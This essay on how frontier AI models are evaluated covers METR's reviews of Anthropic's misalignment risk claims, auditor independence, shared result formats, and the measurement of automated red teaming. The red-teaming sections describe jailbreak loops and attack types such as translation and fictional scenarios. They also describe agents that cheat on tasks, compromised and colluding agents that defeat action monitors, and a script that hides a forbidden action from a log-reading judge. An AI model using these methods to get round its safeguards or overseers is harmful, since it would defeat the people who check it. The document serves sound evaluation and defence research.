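In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because many users will reach the models that way. It also suggests using Codex's open-source version as a common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Rivals have reason to object, because a tool that OpenAI develops alongside its own models may suit those models best.

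### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

OpenAI's guidance is not meant to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has still had to judge claims about misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims with verbal probabilities. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four other claims support it, two in which the danger is rated "unlikely" and two in which it is rated "somewhat unlikely". Their combined weight depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the odds of such misalignment started even and each piece of evidence cut them to a third. Four independent pieces would leave odds of 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1%. If all four relied on the same tests,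 and the model could recognise those tests, they would count as little more than one piece, leaving a probability of about 25%. These figures are invented, but auditors have no agreed method for judging which calculation is nearer the truth.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A buyer could take this as a pass, but not for long, because it depends on the models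 being too weak to do the worst damage.

In November METR published two documents that drew on extensive confidential data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but this greater access did not settle matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote that threshold itself and had revised it since its previous report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,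 saying it could help other developers move faster.

Reviews like these can still change what a company writes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR later updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks outside investigators should first produce and publish new evidence. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could spot an evaluator who was too friendly. This order makes sense because shared technical standards need shared facts. But it conflicts with the redactions, because the evidence most useful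 to other developers' safety teams may also be useful to their research teams.

### What buyers and insurers ask for

Government buyers have so far required much less of AI companies than FIPS 140 requires of encryption vendors. Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that drive decisions about people's rights or safety, before using it. Each agency chooses the test. Another memorandum, M-26-04, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, but the memorandum sets no benchmark for measuring neutrality.

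Insurers can refuse a risk without asking for any test. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that uses such a clause excludes tested and untested systems alike, so it gives customers no reason to test.

In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start. Armilla first assesses the tool and uses its initial performance as the baseline. This is a sensible way to insure a chatbot, but it means each customer's tool is held to a different standard.

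AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, is the closest thing to a specification that an insurer promotes. Early versions required third-party tests at least every three months for problems such as vulnerability to attack, harmful outputs, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, announced early in 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its agents based on its AIUC-1 certificate. The standard sets which subjects to test and how often, but it does not set common tasks, a common judge or a common pass mark. It also mostly serves companies that build products on top of models, so it puts only indirect pressure on model developers.

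| Arrangement | Status | Test method it names |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's two memoranda | Binding on federal agencies | None |
| Armilla's policy | On sale | Comparison with the tool's own earlier performance |
| AIUC-1 | In use, voluntary | Subjects and frequency only |
| September 2026 accord with the White House | Signed, nonbinding | None yet |
| Audits as a condition of public purchasing | Proposal from Brundage and colleagues | Auditors would choose |
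| Explicit AI cover as a condition of public purchasing | Proposal from Brundage and colleagues | None |

If public buyers adopted the last two proposals, they would create the large G in the formula. They would still need to specify which test counts, because otherwise a developer could meet the condition with a report from whichever auditor ran the easiest test.

### One test for every developer

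METR has shown that one assessor can examine several developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily.

An outsider with ordinary customer access can test models without asking the developer for permission. For example, a security company could run the same 25 scenarios on models from every developer and publish how often each model cheated on its task. In a hypothetical set of results, one developer's model cheats in 1% of runs, a second developer's in 5%, and two models from a third developer in 8% and 60%.

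The gap between 1% and 60% would be large enough to guide a buyer. Because the third developer's two models scored differently, a buyer would do better to rely on a test of the particular model than on the developer's name. Small gaps would be less reliable. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between first and second place.

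The security company would decide what counts as cheating. A developer that disagreed could publish its own figures, but it couldn't stop the comparison or quietly substitute a more lenient judge. Publishing the scores wouldn't block any sale, so their influence would depend on buyers reading them. If a bank wrote "under 5% on this measure" into a contract, the score would become a condition of the sale. The security company would then have to keep replacing its scenarios, because developers would train against them. An outsider with only black-box access would also struggle to test for abilities that a model's safeguards hide.

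### When the developer pays the auditor

An honest auditor can still tell readers very little. Suppose a developer chose the most lenient of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers and hired an auditor to check the result. The auditor would rerun the test, get the same figure and certify it. The certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't show how much harsher the other scorers were. An auditor who insisted on a stricter scorer might lose the next contract.

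Auditors can depend on developers in ways other than payment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds only powers that Anthropic can take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably force people with such ties to step aside.

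Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October 2026, meets part of this criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. The team has six researchers. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are better terms than METR had for the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

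Brundage and colleagues propose stronger remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A body like the one that oversees the auditors of US listed companies would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

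An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes this experiment, conducted with Gujarat's environmental regulator on 473 industrial plants. Ordinarily each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

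The second team could catch a false report because everyone measured the same pollutants against the same limit. AI auditors have no such common measurement for most claims, so assigning them at random would remove their incentive to favor clients without giving anyone a way to check their work. Under FIPS 140, by contrast, the vendor does pay the laboratory, but NIST writes the test and the two governments decide on the certificate, so the laboratory has much less room to be lenient. A buyer with the federal government's purchasing power could start the same way with AI, by naming one test for one kind of harm and refusing results from any other test.

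## Shared reporting formats and test software

Developers can adopt a common way of reporting or running tests without any regulator, buyer or auditor demanding it. A format can spread through a network effect, in which each new user makes it more useful to the others. Suppose a laboratory gains b from each other organisation whose results it can read in the shared format, and pays c to convert its own results. With n other users, adopting the format pays if

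bn > c

If b is 0.1 and c is 2 (both invented values), the laboratory joins only when there are more than 20 other users. A free converter that cut c to 0.5 would lower that threshold to five.

A developer that accepts a shared format keeps its own tasks and judge, as it does under China's rules, so it gives up less than it would by accepting a shared test. Outsiders also gain less, because they can compare developers' methods more easily than their scores.

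### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a common template for evaluation results and a public database of records that follow it. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, launched it in February 2026. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the need for it with LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model. Testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they had used different test software. The researchers found results in 31 formats. Translating each into a common format takes 31 converters, compared with 930 to translate each directly into every other.

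This is part of a real record from the database:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `evaluation_name` | GAIA | The benchmark, which tests AI assistants |
| `model_id` | deepseek/deepseek-r1 | The developer and model |
| `inference_platform` | openrouter | The service that ran the model |
| `source_organization_name` | Arcadia Impact | Who produced the result |
| `source_type` | evaluation_run | The result comes from a test log, not a paper or leaderboard |
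| `evaluator_relationship` | third_party | The tester is independent of the developer |
| `eval_library_name` | inspect_ai | The test software |
| `metric_name` | Accuracy | What the score measures |
| `lower_is_better` | false | A higher score is better |
| `score` | 0.115 | The result, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The score equals 3/26, and the other models in the same batch scored 0, 1/26 or 3/26, so the test probably had 26 questions. With so few questions, the difference between 1/26 and 3/26 could easily be chance.

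A full record can also include a margin of error, the judge model and its instructions, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. An optional second file holds every question, answer and score, as well as an agent's use of tools. Contributors can leave most fields blank. The format has no dedicated field for a threat model or a pass mark, the two parts of a specification that the International Network's guide also barely covers.

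About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 more commented informally. A field had to meet three conditions: at least one framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. These conditions keep the format practical, but a detail that developers never publish can fail the first one, however important it is. The design is still changing. In EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, one commenter asked how to record systems that pass work between several models, and the reply deferred this to a later, more modular version.

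Records are filled in mostly by converters, which the coalition wrote for three widely used testing programs: Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. The lm-eval-harness converter, for example, fills in `lower_is_better` by reversing that program's `higher_is_better` setting. The Inspect converter can replace a general model name with the dated version that answered.

Conversion can also introduce errors. If lm-eval-harness supplies no numeric score for an individual answer, the converter records a zero and marks the answer incorrect. On a safety test where 1 means "harmful", a missing score would look like a safe answer. Leaving the score blank would be better.

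By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and it now holds about 230,000 results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so most of the collection is published scores rather than complete test logs.

That helps explain why so many fields are empty. Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight and found that every record included the model's name, but on average only 27% included the service that ran it and 23% included the temperature. Blank fields weaken the network effect because comparing two records requires the same detail in both. If someone picked two formats at random and one record from each, both records would include the temperature only about 5% of the time (0.23² ≈ 0.05).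 Accepting incomplete records lowers c, which makes the database grow faster, but it also lowers b.

### What Evaluation Cards found missing

Evaluation Cards, also from the EvalEval Coalition, combine these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The team based its reporting scheme on 730 separate recommendations from 52 papers and on interviews with 10 people (12 according to the paper's main text). It then applied the scheme to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. The software computes four signals for each result or benchmark.

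| Signal | What it checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record has the minimum settings needed to rerun the test | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is filled in | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the score | Only one party reported 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different sources agree | 51.9% of 181 groups with several reporting organisations differ by more than a 5% threshold |

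For ordinary tests, the reproducibility check covers only two settings, temperature and maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it also covers the test software, the plan the agent follows and the limits on its run. Every agent result lacked the last two. *Evaluation Cards* also compares 180 model and benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

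These rates describe a public collection and probably overstate how much developers leave out, since a developer may publish its temperature setting in a PDF that nobody has copied into the database. The 10.7% completeness figure also partly reflects gaps in the coalition's own collection, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description to import, so the median benchmark probably had none. The comparability check ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. Still, a buyer who relied on public records would face these gaps whatever their cause.

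### STREAM and Audit Cards

Two other standards cover reports written for people to read. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist's 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

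STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so a developer can't rely on readers to look up the human baseline in another paper. Because it grades the reporting and not the test, a thorough description of a poor test could earn full marks, though it would also give readers the information they need to see that the test is poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would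 have changed the company's conclusion.

Omissions like these can change how a reader understands a score. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test where the model picks a single correct answer. On a harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, the test's designers measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The designers published their recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but the case shows why a report should state which version of a test it used.

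All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results are a baseline and don't show that companies ignored it. Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also helped write STREAM, sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose these reports because they were relatively detailed, and some other developers had published much less or nothing.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls for evaluation reports to explain who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The reports would also give the evaluators' justifications, assumptions and limitations.

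The researchers scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators on each of these nine items, from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15), which readers need to know to judge whether an auditor was independent. Reporting varied even within one company, with averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

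### How Inspect settles choices in code

Shared software can settle details that a checklist or report leaves out. If Laboratories A and B ran the same Inspect file with the same judge model, both would send the judge the same introduction, even if nobody mentioned it in a report. Inspect also logs the dataset, model, software versions, generation settings and steps of the run, so an outsider can look for the cause of a difference in results.

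Test results may not be comparable if they come from different versions of the same program. Of 11 GAIA runs in Arcadia Impact's batch, two used a development build of Inspect 0.3.80 and nine used version 0.3.87. The difference may not have affected the scores, but a careful comparison would use the same version for every run.

The data can change too. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with the official ones. They couldn't compare scores on one benchmark because the same HELM recipe had selected different examples after other software in the chain changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for the Pythia model contained empty answers with a score of zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A shared executable specification should therefore list the exact items and software versions, and testers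 should check that the model answered.

The UK AI Security Institute built Inspect, but other organizations use it too. Arcadia Impact runs tests with it, and Hugging Face uses Inspect's format for registering benchmarks on its site. A proposal for Drupal, a system for building websites, matches its test cases and grading rules to Inspect's so that they can work with both Drupal and Inspect. These examples are good evidence of a growing network, but they don't show how much leading developers use Inspect for their own release tests.

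### Common form and common content

A shared reporting format can show that two tests differ, but it does not make them the same. Complete Every Eval Ever records from Laboratories A and B would show that the laboratories gave their judges different instructions. Even so, no formula could convert one laboratory's score into the other's.

Some differences are easier to fix. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, one program gives 5.47 and another 8.79. The total error is identical, but the first program averages it over tokens and the second over words. If the records also give the number of tokens, T, and words, W, a reader can convert the scores:

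word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(T/W)

Here T/W is about 1.28, and 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8.

When two laboratories use different judges, the optional file of questions and answers is the most useful part of a record, because an outsider can mark both sets of stored answers with one judge, without paying to run either model again. Re-marking the answers can't correct for differences in tasks or elicitation, which require a new test.

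### Tests that evaluators cannot publish

Stored answers are also among the most dangerous things to publish, because a successful answer on a weapons test may contain real help with a weapon. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Applied to a test of dangerous abilities, that approach could look like this:

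| Part of the specification | What evaluators can usually publish | What they should restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | The ability tested and the kind of attacker | Details that point to a workable attack |
| System under test | Model version and active safeguards | Unfixed weaknesses in the safeguards |
| Tasks | Number, format, how experts wrote them, and a redacted or invented example | The real questions |
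| Elicitation | Tools, computing budget and number of attempts | Prompts that defeat safeguards |
| Judge | Model, general instructions and agreement with experts | Answer keys and rubrics that contain dangerous answers |
| Statistics and decision rule | Scores, margins of error and, usually, the pass mark | Little or nothing |

The risk of helping someone build a weapon doesn't justify omitting the temperature or sample size, since neither would help with that. Omitted elicitation details are harder to judge because developers may also want to protect commercially valuable methods.

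McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give details that must stay private to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement about them for the public report. STREAM gives credit for this, so secrecy doesn't automatically lower a report's grade. The public still has to trust that body, and a vague statement that testing "followed best practice" would add little. A government institute could go further by collecting several developers' stored answers, marking them all with the same judge and publishing only the scores.

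### Whether leading developers have joined

Hugging Face offers contributors a large audience. In February 2026 it launched Community Evals, which displays scores on models' pages and collects them into leaderboards. The feature was still in beta when InfoQ (2026) described it. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how a converter sends scores there with a link to the full record. The converter works for four benchmarks so far and checks for conflicting scores before submitting anything.

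This should attract contributors, but a Hugging Face entry requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. The link to the full record is optional, and a model's owner can hide results on the model's page. A developer could therefore gain the publicity without explaining its methods, or hide an outsider's unflattering score from the page buyers are most likely to read.

Other formats still compete for users. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* defines the company's own files, and OpenEval organises its records around individual test questions. Competition between formats is less damaging than competition between tests, since one converter can import a rival format's results into the shared database. The Drupal proposal would build on Every Eval Ever instead of adding another format.

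OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have apparently made no public commitment to use Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards, STREAM or Audit Cards. IBM and Hugging Face researchers help lead Every Eval Ever, one of its contributors works at Meta, and experts from frontier companies commented on STREAM, but none of this requires a company to report in a particular way.

The network effect is probably weakest for the leading developers, because volunteers already copy their scores into the database. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems there, and they get attention whether or not they fill in the missing fields. Smaller developers' results are easier to overlook, so they have more to gain from a complete record.

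The EU's AI Office could change this with little extra work. Signatories to the Code of Practice already have to report how they ran and scored their tests, and the Office could ask them to attach the same information as a machine-readable file. Companies could leave sensitive fields out of the public version, and the Office could use software to compare their judges, sample sizes and settings.

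## Automated red teaming and the need for a common threat model

Automated red teaming, which uses software to search for ways to make a model misbehave, is one of the techniques that *To Be or to Game* expects to push developers toward a shared specification language. A company can red team its own models without such a language, but the lack of one causes problems when someone compares the results of two companies or two attacks.

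Most of the tools follow the same loop:

1. The tester chooses a goal, such as getting a chatbot to help with a serious crime.
2. A program, often another language model, writes a prompt meant to achieve the goal.
3. The target model answers.
4. A judge decides whether the answer achieves the goal.
5. If it doesn't, the program writes a new prompt in light of the answer, and the loop repeats until the program succeeds or its budget runs out.

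The budget can be measured in answers, computing or money. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

The tester runs the loop on a list of goals and reports an attack success rate, which is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked. If a program sends ten prompts for each of 50 goals and gets exactly one harmful answer for each of 20 goals, the success rate is 40%, although only 4% of the prompts worked.

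An attack success rate measured with one combination of attacking program, target and judge may not hold for another, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the three as a single unit.

### What two success rates must have in common

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons resemble a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. They propose that testers first write down a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

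- a success criterion, s, which is the exact rule for which answers count as harmful
- a goal distribution, D, which is the population of harmful requests that matter
- conditions, C, which cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints

A real test only approximates s with a judge and D with a list of requests. The tester also needs a rule for combining results, such as scoring one answer per request or counting a request as a success if any of 50 attempts succeeds. Together these choices define a true probability of success, which the attack success rate estimates.

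A comparison of two rates is valid if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and if each rate accurately measures its own probability, which they call measurement validity. Confidence intervals can't make a comparison valid if it fails either condition.

The main example is an earlier comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack sampled 392 answers to each request and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the second sampled only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among 392 is about 98%, so the gap between the rates doesn't show that the first attack is better.

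Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition by drawing 49 answers to each of 100 requests at a range of sampling settings. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success among 49 rose steadily as the answers became more random.

In one study, Llama 2 7B was sent 160 harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best method scored 88% on the same model and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to cast doubt on how much the elaborate methods add. A new attack should at least outperform sending the plain request the same number of times.

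The list of requests can also match D poorly. The same set of 160 includes ten requests about political activities that supposedly break OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

### Repeated attempts

If attempts succeed independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

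1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, this comes to about 63% over 100 attempts. The formula works for a single request with a fixed chance of success, but it can be badly wrong when applied to an average across requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 1% of the time on a list of 100 requests, so a test with one attempt per request couldn't tell them apart. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each request, so 100 attempts at each would draw harmful answers to about 63 of them. The second fails half the time on two requests and never on the other 98, so 100 attempts at each would draw harmful answers to only two.

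Attempts aren't independent in practice, partly because some requests are harder than others. After 50 failures on a request, a tester has good evidence that the request is hard and the next attempt will probably fail too. Red teaming programs also adapt, so each prompt depends on the earlier answers. The chance of success may rise as the program learns, or stay low if it keeps refining a bad idea.

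Feng and colleagues allow for differences between requests by assuming that their chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the success rate after n attempts, the estimated rate after a larger number N is

R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)ᵃ

where the exponent a is small if many requests are nearly impossible to break. For example, if the rate is 60% after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the formula gives about 84% after 1,000. If every request were equally hard, the rate would be above 99.9%. In their tests, the researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

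Estimating the risk from a patient attacker this way takes few resources, but the estimate assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the same process. An attacker who changes approach halfway through could do much better than predicted.

Attack success rates also rise at different speeds as the attempt budget grows. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another at one attempt but more successful by the 15th. A tester who chose the budget after seeing these results could make either attack look stronger. A developer could likewise stop testing just before its model's failure rate rose. Testers should therefore fix the budget and the stopping rule in advance. Preferably, they should also report the rate at several budgets, which takes little extra work if the software logs every attempt. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak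 and Kurban (2026) also call for testers to state attempt budgets and threat models beforehand.

The rule for combining results across attempts needs the same care. An attacker who wants one dangerous answer needs a jailbreak to work once, while someone who sells jailbreaks needs them to work reliably. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed on more than one attempt.

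An attack's settings are another hidden part of the budget. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks against Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 100 requests.

| Attack | Settings tried | Average success rate | Best single setting | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that keeps revising its prompts | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
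| A code taught to the target by example | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

They want researchers to publish the whole distribution, because the best setting overstates the typical result and understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. The proposal is sensible, but an attacker who tries 36 settings also makes 36 attempts, so some of the increase in the last column may come from repetition rather than from varying the settings. A fairer comparison would give the best single setting 36 attempts as well.

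### How a judge's errors bias the rate

Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The judge will on average report a rate of

Tα + F(1 − α)

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of a set of requests. A judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second model's. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet it rates 46% of the first model's answers as harmful and 60% of the second's. The difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues, who give this example, recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

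Such differences do occur. Claude 2.1, for example, had a distinctive way of giving safe answers that two judges in an earlier study often mistook for harmful ones. The judges rarely made this error with other models.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges on answers that people had already labelled. Five of them need a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one, so the differences between them came from their methods. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on a set of 330 answers, at 95.2%. It also did best on a second set of 400. JADES's developers created the second set but not the first, so its lead probably isn't only due to being tested on their own data.

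JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, correctly classified 85.5% of the 330 answers, of which people had marked only 73 as successful attacks. Mu's figures imply that the judge counted about 85 successes, of which about 30 were false, and missed about 18 real ones. Because these errors partly cancelled out, the judge's total was fairly close to the human count. But a developer who used the judge to decide which answers to fix would have spent about a third of its effort on answers that were not successful attacks.

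### An experiment that changed the judge and the budget

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with the same 50 harmful requests and scored the answers with three judges. The first counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows StrongREJECT's instructions to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing an answer is.

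| What the researchers tested | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain requests to Llama 2, 100 answers each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

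The budget mattered just as much. On one model, a rewriting attack beat the fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%, but it could draw up to 25 answers per request, across five separate searches, while the fictional scenarios drew only one. When the researchers allowed each attack five answers, the fictional scenarios won by 66% to 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack to a single search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

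The last row of the table shows results for Llama 2 without any attack. When the model answered each plain request once, all three judges reported a success rate of 0%. After 100 answers per request, they reported between 50% and 100%. One author read the answers and estimated 42%, using informal criteria. Even that lower figure suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of how a model will behave when someone keeps asking.

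The models were small and mostly old, and the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment to measure chance variation. Nobody had checked the Qwen3-30B judge against human labels in this setting, and the same model helped run two of the attacks. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over to current frontier models, but the reversals are too large to ignore.

### Formats that describe the adversary

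ORBIT is open-source software for testing groups of AI agents that work together. In *ORBIT* (2026), Hagag, Anderson and colleagues describe how a researcher writes an experiment in a configuration file, which includes a description of the attack. This is what such a description could contain, with invented values:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of attack | One compromised agent in a team of four |
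| Knowledge | The attacker knows the agents' roles but not their instructions |
| Budget | Three malicious messages |
| Persistence | The agent stays compromised for the whole task |
| Number of compromised agents | One |
| Timing | From the second turn |
| Success criterion | Any agent carries out a harmful action |

Other researchers can then change one field and keep the rest fixed. When Hagag and colleagues did this, they found that software that checked every action cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points on coding tasks, but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. A company that advertised only the 60-point cut would mislead buyers about colluding agents, even though the figure is accurate.

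ORBIT runs on Inspect, so users can build on software that many evaluators already know. Its designers intend it for researchers who study monitoring, collusion and coordination failures. The attacks in their experiments follow fixed templates and don't adapt to the defence, so the results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. A language model still judges whether an agent did something harmful.

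For some attacks on agents, a formula can replace that judge. RAS-Eval, the agent benchmark based on formal rules, has 800 attack tasks in which success is defined by a temporal logic formula about the agent's actions and the state of the computer. In one example, an agent editing a document runs a script that secretly creates a forbidden folder, and a later step deletes the folder. A judge who saw only the text log and the final state of the computer would find nothing wrong. A program can check the rule "at every step, the folder does not exist", which fails as soon as the folder appears.

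This removes the judge's errors of interpretation, but someone still has to think of the rule, and the method works only for harms that leave a trace in a computer system.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has made one of the most serious attempts at a shared jailbreak test. An early version tested 39 anonymized models, and all did worse under attack than on ordinary safety questions. MLCommons named developers, companies that deploy AI, security researchers, auditors and policymakers as the intended users, but warned that the judge's error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

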